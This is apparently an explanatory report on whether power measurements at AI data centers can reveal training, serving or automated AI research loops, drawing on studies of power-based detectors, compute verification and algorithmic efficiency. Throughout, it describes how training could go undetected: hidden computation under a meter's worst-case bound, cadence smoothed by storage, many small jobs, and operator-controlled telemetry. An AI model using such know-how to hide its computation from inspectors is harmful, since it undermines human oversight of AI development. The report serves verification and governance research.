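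Operators may also limit the power of their chips so that a site can hold more of them. This makes the power draw of different workloads more similar. Pretraining at 640 W and busy serving at 600 W would both draw about 500 W under a 500 W limit. The performance loss can be modest. For matrix multiplication on the H100, *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* found that each step up in the limit between 500 and 700 W added only about 10% to performance. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), operators also study whether they can install more servers than the site could power if all of them peaked at once. A site with more servers under tighter limits stays closer to its total power capacity whatever workloads it runs.

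### The daily cycle

Serving traffic rises and falls each day because customers send most of their requests while they are awake, and averaging over several days hides this pattern. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a year of traffic on a production platform. Requests peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings UTC, roughly the working day in the United States, and fell overnight and at weekends. The pattern persisted as total traffic rose through mid-2025 and declined into early 2026. *CATS* (2026) cites earlier studies in which peak traffic was more than twice the off-peak level.

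Halving the number of requests does not necessarily halve power draw. If the operator concentrates the remaining requests on half of the servers and leaves the others idle, utilisation might fall from 80% to 40%. In the simulation of the serving site, IT power then falls from 66% to 39% of its rated level, a drop of about 41%. If the operator instead spreads the requests over all the servers, each may still be near the flat part of its power curve, so the drop could be much smaller. Either way, a site that only served customers could have a nightly dip in power several times larger than the estimated difference between serving and research.

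Research can fill that dip because experiments do not need to return results within seconds. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (2026) uses records from one day at the Chinese company Alibaba, when many batch jobs waited before starting while online jobs ran almost immediately. The records date from 2020, before chatbots became a large part of the load, but batch jobs can still wait longer than online ones. A company also needs enough chips for its busiest hour of serving, so some are free at night.

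Research run by people has a daily rhythm. Vercellino and colleagues based their simulated training site on about six months of job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops language models. Job submissions at the laboratory rose after 8 in the morning and peaked after 4 in the afternoon. At 40% or 60% utilisation, the simulated site's power followed this pattern. At 80%, jobs waited 6.5 hours on average, the queue kept the chips busy overnight, and the daily cycle in power almost disappeared.

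Agents can start experiments at any hour, so automated research could flatten the daily cycle in power draw at a site where chips used to sit idle overnight. It would make little difference at a site with a long queue. The size of the effect depends on how busy labs already keep their chips at night with training runs, experiments and customers' batch jobs, and published traces offer little evidence on that. Serving traces leave out other jobs on the same chips, and the Alibaba and Shanghai records are from 2020 and 2023. A smaller nightly dip at a lab's data center could result from AI agents, a longer queue of ordinary experiments or more customers in Asia.

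## How much computation, and how much progress, does a power reading imply?

To estimate how fast a lab's research was moving, an outsider who knew its data center's exact power draw would still need to know two things. The first is how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy, which depends on the job. The second is how much progress the lab gets from those operations, which depends on its algorithms, and these improve every year. Both quantities can change while the power draw stays the same.

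### From watts to operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) take the position of an inspector who wants to check a developer's account of its computing. They describe a chip's power draw as:

P = rF + P₀

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is overhead, such as leakage current and cooling. The unit of r is the picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule, so a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each need 1 W.

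If r were constant, the inspector could subtract the overhead, divide by r and get F. But r depends on what the chip is doing:

r = αCV²/N

C is the electrical capacitance of the chip's circuits, α the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V the voltage, and N the number of operations the chip completes per cycle. Clock speed cancels out because a faster clock raises switching power and operation rate in the same proportion. It still affects r indirectly, since a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Raising the voltage from 10% below normal to 10% above changes r by a factor of about 1.5.

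The number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and the chip can process more of them per cycle. Nvidia's A100 has a peak rate of 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 in five formats and found that energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5. Changing the data changed the energy by a factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Fetching the data from more distant memory added only 4%, though it would probably add more in jobs limited by memory speed.

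The chip's total energy use per operation was 0.786 pJ for 8-bit operations on zeros and 19.5 pJ for 32-bit operations on the most demanding data. A reading of 1,000 joules could therefore mean about 1,270 trillion operations or only 51 trillion, a 25-fold difference. If the inspector knew that the chip had used 16-bit numbers, the range would narrow to about 460–910 trillion, still a factor of two.

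These cases are extreme, since multiplying zeros does no useful work, and power is a better guide to ordinary computation. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, a single line relating arithmetic rate to power had an average error of about 10% across training jobs on the same type of chip. But to estimate the arithmetic rate from a power reading with such a line, an outsider would have to know which chips the site had and that they were training a model.

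### How much computation a meter can miss

Kimpson and colleagues also calculate how much computation the inspector could be missing in the worst case. They assume the inspector has a perfect meter and the operator did the work it declared. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that would still fit the reading, divided by what the chip could have done over the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. A β of 1 means the inspector cannot rule out a whole chip's worth of extra computation.

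Two limits apply, and β is the smaller of them:

Energy limit = [h(r₂ − r₁)M + ΔP₀] / (rₓM)

Time limit = (1 − h)γ

The declared work takes up a share h of the chip's peak rate M. Each declared operation uses between r₁ and r₂ of energy, an extra operation uses at least rₓ, and the overhead power is uncertain by ΔP₀. The factor γ is the peak speed of the undeclared work divided by that of the declared work. It equals 2 if the undeclared work uses 8-bit numbers and the declared work uses 16-bit numbers.

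Suppose the declared work uses 42% of an A100's 16-bit capacity. The inspector doesn't know whether each operation took 1.10 or 2.19 pJ, which leaves about 143 W unexplained, and uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 W. The lowest energy that Kimpson and colleagues measured for one extra 8-bit operation was 0.51 pJ, so 184 W could support about 361 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The time limit is also 1.16 times that peak, because 58% of the period remains and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the declared work used any other share of capacity, the limit on undeclared work would be lower, so 1.16 is the worst case.

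This figure is an upper bound that may be unreachable in practice, because it assumes the worst case for every uncertainty at once. It also relies on the published peak rates. In the tests, the A100 was only 1.25 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and using that ratio would lower the bound to 0.91. For a lower bound, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs that had the same declared work and were indistinguishable by the energy test. In one pair, computation differed by 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for an inspector who knows only the energy, the declared work and its format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

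More information can lower the upper bound a great deal. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and memory use, and the energy the declared work takes when the inspector reruns it | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work needs at least as much energy per operation as a measured language-model workload | 0.071 |
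| The chip had its programs and data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The rerun is much less useful if the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, because β then stays near 1. No independent way to observe the clock is ready for use. The 0.34 figure also depends on the inspector's chips and the operator's differing by only 0.05 pJ per operation. A difference of 0.2 pJ, which might arise between chips from different manufacturers, would raise the figure to about 0.54.

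The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the chip was doing. For the language-model workload, Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a trained model as it processed real text. This part needed at least 2.53 pJ per extra operation, about five times the 0.51 pJ in the worst case. They do not claim that all useful computation needs this much energy, so 0.059 applies only to similar workloads.

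The measurements come from the on-chip energy counters of seven A100s of the same model. Repeating the main measurements on three more of these cards gave results within 2–3% of the first. The computing platform did not allow control of the clock, so the factor of 1.5 for voltage is estimated from chip physics. A meter on the power supply would also record conversion losses and cooling, which would make β larger. Nobody has yet worked out a corresponding bound for a whole data center.

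An outsider who relies on public data knows much less than this inspector, because they have no list of declared work and no meter reading. But β applies to an operator who is trying to mislead, and a lab that only keeps its work private has no reason to disguise its power draw.

### Better algorithms at constant power

Even an exact count of operations would be a poor measure of progress, because labs keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer operations. Researchers usually measure these gains in algorithmic efficiency by how much the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

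Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related capability C to training computation F:

C = k ln F + b

A higher b means better algorithms, and k is how much capability rises with more computation. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama gave an average k of 0.168. The comparison was made within generations because models in the same generation share training methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

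The range around this estimate is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 2 models imply a yearly gain of 4 times, and the Llama 3.1 models imply 20 times. Estimating k from all models with known training computation gives 2.7 times, though this method tends to underestimate the gain because newer models usually have both better algorithms and more computation. Using the models with the best algorithms, instead of those with the highest capability, raises the main estimate to 9 times.

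If training computation stayed constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on this scale (range 0.1 to 0.5). The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better algorithms may account for more than half of the progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar picture, citing a 2024 study that found efficiency gains of roughly 2–6 times a year, while the computation used for the largest training runs grew about fivefold.

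A research loop also depends on how efficiently models run after training, which determines how many AI researchers a lab's chips can support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines effective compute as the physical stock of chips multiplied by the research output each unit of computing supplies on automated tasks. The paper gives half the weight in its efficiency estimate to the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three studies of training.

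| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training, fixed capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Tadepalli, running models | Science questions, fixed score | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Tadepalli, language-model training | Models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Tadepalli, image recognition | Training, fixed accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Tadepalli, gains independent of scale | Training, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1× | Not reported |
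| Tadepalli, combined | Weighted average of the four | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

A record of power use contains no information about the rate of efficiency progress, and this uncertainty matters a great deal for the software-only hypothesis. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

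Algorithmic gains that don't depend on scale appear to be small, which suggests that small training runs benefit less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms may have become only 20 times more efficient over a decade for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, which one A100 could finish in about half a minute at its 16-bit peak. An earlier study had put the decade's gain at 22,000 times. These estimates work out to average gains of 1.35 and 2.7 times a year, respectively. A lab with a fixed stock of chips may therefore gain less from better algorithms than the historical rates suggest.

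Progress was also uneven. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The average yearly gain is therefore a poor prediction for any particular year. If an AI system found another improvement as large as the transformer, it could make a lab's chips far more productive without changing their power draw.

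### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

Anthropic has a direct example of AI improving the software that trains AI. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

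A power meter would show very little of such a gain. An H100 draws roughly ten times as much power at full load as it does when idle. Even if the original code left the chip almost idle and the new code used it fully, a 52-fold speed-up would cut the energy per run by more than a factor of five. The operator could use the time saved for more runs, and the meter would then show only a busier chip. If the chip was already busy, its power draw might not change at all.

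The 52-fold figure is much larger than any likely gain in overall research speed. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up and says it depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Experts have already worked extensively on the code for a lab's largest training runs, so it probably has less room for improvement. The comparison between models on the same task is better evidence that AI systems are improving at this kind of work.

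The rest of the research process also limits the gain. If a task takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up:

Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With s at 52, speeding up a task that took 10% of the time makes the whole process only 1.11 times as fast. If the task took half the time, the process becomes 1.96 times as fast, and even an infinite speed-up of that task could not make the process more than twice as fast. Anthropic has already met this problem, as people there now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

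Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic, because researchers can move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and more work on one task can partly make up for less on another. Tadepalli's model allows for both. If AI can do a share a of research tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output by at most:

Maximum increase = 1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half of the tasks could raise output by at most 5.9 times. If tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, σ is zero and the limit is 2, as in Amdahl's law. No direct estimate of σ exists for AI research, so the true limit could be well below 5.9.

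Anthropic's other figures also suggest that the gain is smaller on broader measures. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its research staff reported a fourfold gain in output. These figures come from different groups and baselines, so they do not measure how much of the 52-fold gain carries over to research as a whole.

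### The same megawatts a year later

Suppose a site draws 100 MW all year and its chips perform the same number of operations each day. If the lab's algorithms improve at Tadepalli's central rate of 2.5 times a year, it ends the year with as much effective computation as a 250 MW site would have had with the old algorithms:

- Power draw: 100 MW × 1 = 100 MW
- Effective computation: 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 times the starting level (1.5 to 7.5 times across Tadepalli's range)

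## Can a fast power meter tell training from serving?

Large training runs and busy serving draw similar average power, but a meter that takes several readings a second could help tell them apart. During a large training run, thousands of chips raise and lower their power together about once a second, while serving has no such steady rhythm. In simulations, a detector based on this rhythm finds nearly all large training runs. Its developers have not yet tested it on a real data center, and it would probably miss research that consists of many small jobs.

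### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run repeats the same cycle, called an iteration. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange their results, and all of them wait for the slowest before the next iteration starts. Computing takes much more power than exchanging data, so the whole run's power draw rises and falls with each iteration, in a regular pattern called the iteration cadence.

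*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the cycle using published measurements. In the model, computing fills 55–80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% for the rest. If the chips reach their maximum power while computing, they average 87–94% of it, which fits the 89–93% that Morrison and colleagues measured during Olmo 3's pretraining.

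At a site with 100,000 chips of 1 kilowatt each, a 30% drop in chip power is 30 megawatts. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, caused power swings of tens of megawatts. Less regular events, such as the start or end of a run, can also cause such swings.

Serving also runs in steps, and at each step a server generates one token for every request in its batch. But requests constantly join and leave the batch, so the work per step keeps changing, and new prompts arrive at irregular times. Separate servers also don't need to stay synchronized. The power draw of a serving site therefore fluctuates at many frequencies, with no dominant one.

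### A detector that follows a drifting line

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a detector for the cadence. They considered an inspector with a meter at a data center who wants to know whether the operator is training a model while claiming to serve one. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated two versions of a site.

In the training version, one large run has 90% of the site's peak computing power, while four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. In the serving version, inference replaces the large run and the eight small jobs stay. Kimpson and colleagues used Ko and Zhu's model to simulate the power draw of the training jobs. Each training run has a cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz). They wrote the inference model themselves and deliberately made its power draw fluctuate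 more than that of training at the frequencies the detector searches.

In practice, an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for tens of seconds to hours, so the simulation lets the large run's cadence drift.

The detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The result is a spectrogram, a map with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A steady training run appears on it as a bright straight line and a drifting run as a wavy one. The brightness of each point is:

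L = ln(S / S̃)

S is the strength of the fluctuation at that frequency, and S̃ is the median strength across the band in the same frame. Dividing by the median keeps a change in overall power from looking like a line.

The detector then searches for the brightest path that does not jump around too much. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path without scoring every possible one separately. Engineers have used this kind of tracking in sonar, and physicists in searches for gravitational waves. The score of the best path is:

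V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the path's position on the frequency scale in frame j. The maximum is over all possible paths. The first sum adds up the brightness along the path, and the second counts how many frequency steps the path takes from frame to frame. Each step subtracts λ from the path's score, and Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. A step therefore raises the score only if it adds more than 1 to the total brightness, for instance by reaching one point that is more than 2.7 times as strong.

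The detector finds a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of the simulated serving recordings exceeded. Points on a path with that score are typically about 2.5 times as strong as the median of their frame, or more if the path has taken many steps.

At this 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found all of the training runs when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation), 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which looks for one sharp peak over the whole recording, found 98% of the runs when there was no drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because drift spreads the peak over many frequencies.

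Kimpson and colleagues also built a benchmark test and gave it the average spectrum of each version of the site. It detected every run, so a better detector could gain at most four percentage points in this simulation.

Under continuous monitoring, one false alarm per 100 recordings adds up to about three a day at a site that only serves customers, since a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. The inspector can reduce this number by combining evidence from successive recordings. A test that did this wrongly flagged only three of 2,000 serving sites, each simulated for one day.

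### How fast the meter has to be

The detector needs at least two readings a second. It found only 33% of the training runs at one reading a second, and did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing, which makes a cycle faster than 1 Hz look like a slower one. A cadence of 1.3 Hz, for example, appears at 0.7 Hz, where the detector can still find it. Many meters filter out fast changes to prevent aliasing, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

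Each reading must also average over no more than half a second. Averaging over a window of τ seconds leaves this share of a swing at frequency f:

Share left = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

| Averaging window | Share of a 1 Hz swing left | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 94% |
| 1 second | 0% | 32% |
| 15 minutes | 0% | Not tested |

With a one-second window, the detector still finds some runs because most cadences are a little faster or slower than 1 Hz.

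The 15-minute meters used for billing in Texas average power over about 900 cycles of a 1 Hz cadence. If a window contains a whole number of cycles, the highs and lows cancel exactly. Otherwise, at most about 1/(900π) of the swing remains, or 0.035%. A 30 MW swing would then change a reading by about 11 kilowatts at a site that draws more than 200 MW. Ordinary changes in load would hide that, and readings 15 minutes apart could not show a one-second cycle in any case. Utilities and governments publish load data at even longer intervals.

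### Experiments on real chips

Researchers have tested related methods on real hardware, but only on single chips or small groups. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each doing inference and three types of training, along with 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip.

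The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. About 55% of the recordings were of training, so always guessing training would have been about 55% accurate.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the chip's power when it updated the model's parameters. The dip occurs because memory speed limits this step. It appears even when a chip runs alone and has no others to wait for, but only a very fast sensor can record it in detail. The classifier worked almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 readings a second. That is still thousands of times more than the roughly ten a second that Kimpson and colleagues expect from a meter for a rack or a whole site.

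*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses readings from sensors built into Nvidia chips. The readings were taken once a second and covered nine values, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The data come from 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours in all, on nine types of chip ranging from a laptop model to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On ordinary workloads, it was at least 99.4% accurate even for a type of chip left out of its training data.

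One reading a second is too slow to follow a pattern that repeats every second, so this classifier must rely mainly on other signs, such as average power, memory use and slower patterns. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At a serving site with 100,000 chips, that rate would mean about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any moment, unless the inspector combined readings across chips or over time.

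Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will always reveal training, because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running a model on it. Their argument holds if the inspector knows how much text the chips have processed, but a power reading does not show this, and a serving chip can use as much energy as a training chip by processing more text. The chip's readings also pass through software that the operator controls. To trust them, an inspector would need tamper-resistant hardware that engineers have yet to develop.

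In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor only on permitted work, meaning serving and idle time, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. On the test day, the serving recordings contained 188 complete training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so those detections are weaker evidence.

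The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. Less than half an hour was serving, too little to rule out six false alarms an hour. The monitor also has to be trained on every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the training data, the monitor flagged all prompt processing. In another test, the monitor raised no alarms on permitted work but missed all 188 episodes because of gaps in the data and a badly set threshold.

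Across these studies, operators who disguise their training can lower the detection rate in some tests, but doing so usually costs them efficiency.

### Other causes of a rhythm, and equipment that hides it

The results for whole sites depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu could compare their training model only loosely with public power traces and engineers' experience, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. The inference model has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues have not checked it against any measured traces. If real serving is more rhythmic than in their model, the false-alarm rate could be well above 1%. An inspector could reduce this risk by setting the threshold from recordings of the same site made when it was known not to be training.

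Loads other than training can have a rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five that do not train a model, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, a power controller that switches back and forth, and customer requests that arrive in regular waves. They ran three classifiers on the traces, using several features of the signal, including the Viterbi score. Each classifier classified at least 97% of the traces from each load as training.

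Some legitimate AI work may have the same problem. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process prompts under steady demand, and large batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model. Evaluations are an ordinary part of AI research, so the detector could react to research that involves no training.

Equipment can also cause the opposite problem by smoothing out the cadence before it reaches the meter. Batteries or other storage can supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge while the chips communicate. Operators have good reasons to install it, because large swings in power draw strain the grid. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the continent's grid reliability, issued its most serious type of alert about large computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports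 that the alert followed significant oscillations and sudden losses of more than 1,000 MW of load.

Weak smoothing makes little difference to the detector. In the simulation, removing half of the power swing in a band around the cadence lowered detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90–100% of the swing around 1.0–1.2 Hz lowered it to 45–63%. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely. Such storage would erase the signal, but an inspector could recover it by putting a meter between the storage and the chips.

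### A research loop with no dominant run

A research loop could look very different from one large training run, because it might run thousands of small experiments alongside the agents' inference. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate such a site, but some of their results are relevant.

The detector found every large run, even when the run's share of the site's computing power was cut from 90% to 20%. But the freed computing power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, not to inference. At a share of 20%, each of the eight other jobs would have had 10%, so the site was still only training, and the detector could have found one of those jobs instead. In a separate test, the three classifiers also caught every training run that used half of a site's power alongside unrelated work.

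The simulated serving site more closely resembles a research loop. Inference accounted for 90% of its peak power, and the eight small training and fine-tuning jobs accounted for 1.25% each. Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold using this site, so it flags only 1% of the site's recordings and treats a small amount of scattered training as normal.

What happens between these cases is not in the paper, but the model's settings allow a rough estimate. A training run's 30% drop produces a fluctuation at its cadence with a mean square of about 0.013, in units of the run's peak power squared. The model's serving noise has a mean square of about 0.003 in each of the detector's frequency steps, in units of the peak serving power squared. If the run has a share s of the site's peak power and inference has a share q, the ratio is:

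Training signal ÷ serving noise ≈ 4.5 × M × (s/q)²

M is the number of independent groups of servers. In the simulation, all serving fluctuates as one group, so M is 1. A real site would have many groups whose fluctuations partly cancel, which would make training easier to see.

If inference uses the rest of the power, the signal from a training run equals the noise when the run's share is about 32% with one independent group (M = 1), or about 4.5% with 100. Reliable detection would need a somewhat stronger signal.

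Now suppose 1,000 equal training jobs share half of the site's power, inference uses the other half, and M is 100. Each job uses 0.05% of the site's power, and its signal is about 2,200 times weaker than the noise. The jobs' signals do not add up to a clear line because each job has its own cadence. Together they would make the site's power swing by only about 0.5%, spread over many frequencies.

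The smallest jobs may have almost no cadence to detect. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4% on a single A100, which has no other chips to exchange data with. A reinforcement learning run could also go undetected if it waits for long rollouts and updates the model less than once every 3.3 seconds, which puts its cadence below the search band.

The detector would therefore probably not go off at a site where AI agents run many small experiments. A few medium-sized experiments on hundreds or thousands of chips, or a bulk evaluation, could set it off. Kimpson's single-chip monitor, by contrast, flags any unfamiliar work, so agents that kept writing new experiments could trigger it much of the time.

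If a lab ended a large training run and moved the chips to small experiments, an inspector might still notice that a long-running cadence had disappeared. But the cadence would also disappear if the lab used those chips to serve customers.

### Who could install such a meter?

An operator could install a suitable meter at its own site, but outsiders would have to trust the operator's readings. An inspector needs access to the site to install an independent meter. Most proposals for such access concern future international agreements on AI.

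Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras. Inspectors with that much access could presumably install a power meter too. Scher and Thiergart think classifying a chip's work from its power consumption is probably difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors, but could be feasible if the inspectors also get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same chips.

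*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes a more limited use for power meters. The operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would use secure chips to check the declarations, for instance by reproducing some of the work. The inspectors would also compare the total declared computation with an estimate from power meters and other sensors, which they could add to existing data centers. This comparison would be rough unless they knew a great deal about the work, because the energy per operation varies widely.

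Other proposals rely less on power measurements. The default design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses network taps, which monitor the data that chips exchange. The taps' records can identify individual runs of a model, which is far more detail than a power trace contains. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but others would need major investment in new equipment.

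None of these proposals or experiments describes an independent meter in use at a working AI data center. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Baker co-wrote the RAND paper and the simulation study, Kulp co-wrote the RAND paper and the study with 930 recordings, and Kimpson worked on the simulation study and the 23.4-hour experiment. An independent test at a real site would be much stronger evidence than another simulation.

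### Could sensors on the grid see the cadence?

Utilities already have sensors outside data centers that are fast enough. Synchrophasors measure voltage and current many times a second, with clocks synchronised across the grid. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026), a year of synchrophasor data from the utility Dominion Energy contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz from a data center. People first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

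This shows that sensors outside the fence can pick up a data center's rhythm, but not that the rhythm came from a large training run. A frequency of 0.40 Hz is below the 0.5–1.5 Hz that Ko and Zhu's model uses for training, though it is within their range for fine-tuning. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, power management on a single A100 also produced a cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz. Power management is probably not the explanation, because the cycles of many separate chips would partly cancel, but it cannot be ruled out from the frequency alone.

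In another case, Dominion's sensors recorded an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz that lasted two hours and came from an area with many data centers. The owner of one site confirmed that its backup power equipment was the cause, so the oscillation was unrelated to the chips' workload.

Oscillations can be hard to trace to their source because they travel a long way. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes a 2019 case in which a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW swing at 0.25 Hz that still measured 50 MW in New England. Ko and Zhu found in simulations that power swings from AI work can also amplify the grid's natural oscillations, so the size of a swing at a distant sensor may be a poor guide to its size at the data center. A sensor at the data center's grid connection would avoid most of these problems.

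Utilities may soon have more such sensors near data centers. The US Department of Energy describes a report that recommends monitoring large loads with both synchrophasors and recorders that capture the full electrical waveform. But in a Q&A session published by NASPI (2026), a forum for synchrophasor users, an attendee said that very few waveforms from real data centers are public.

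## Would a research loop on hardware a lab already owns be visible?

Public records would probably not reveal a lab's automated research unless the lab put idle chips to work or built something new. Even then, the records would show only more electricity use or more buildings, and growing customer demand causes both. How much a site's power draw changes depends on whether the lab takes chips from its human researchers or customers, uses idle ones, or buys more.

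### Four cases at a 1 GW site

Suppose a site has a power capacity of 1 GW, of which 800 MW is IT power, so its PUE is 1.25. Serving customers uses 60% of the chips and research uses the other 40%. The IT equipment draws 70% of its peak power when serving customers, 80% when doing research and 20% when idle. These percentages are all assumptions, and the example also makes the simplifying assumption that cooling and other overhead are proportional to IT power.

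The power draw changes least if AI agents take over experiments that human researchers used to run. The research stays on the same chips, so under these assumptions the site draws as much power as before. Anthropic describes such a shift when it writes that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

A lab could also take chips away from its customers. If it moves 30% of all the chips from serving to research, the increase is:

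- IT power: 800 MW × 30% × (80% − 70%) = 24 MW
- Whole site: 24 MW × 1.25 = 30 MW

Half of the chips that served customers would then be doing research. The lab would probably have to rent replacements elsewhere or limit how much customers could use its models, and outsiders might notice the limits well before they noticed 30 MW.

Idle chips make a much bigger difference. If 15% of the chips go from idle to busy, the increase is:

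- IT power: 800 MW × 15% × (80% − 20%) = 72 MW
- Whole site: 72 MW × 1.25 = 90 MW

The lab could also add hardware. Another 100 MW of IT capacity, about as much as one building at Abilene, would draw 80 MW when used for research, or 100 MW including overhead. The loop would no longer run on a fixed stock of chips, but labs keep buying hardware.

### With measured values, the sign can change

The assumed 70% for serving and 80% for research are nearly the reverse of the best available measurements. Vercellino and colleagues found that a busy serving site draws about 80% of its servers' rated power, and their data suggest 71–73% for a mix of agents and small experiments. With these values, moving 30% of the chips to research lowers the site's draw by 21–27 MW.

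A large training run would instead raise power draw. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, serving averages half of its peak power above a fixed overhead, though they have not checked this value against measured traces. Including the overhead, serving averages about 61% of the maximum and a large training run about 92%. On those figures, moving the same chips from serving to one large training run would add about 93 MW. An observer would therefore have to look for anything from a fall of 27 MW to a rise of 93 MW.

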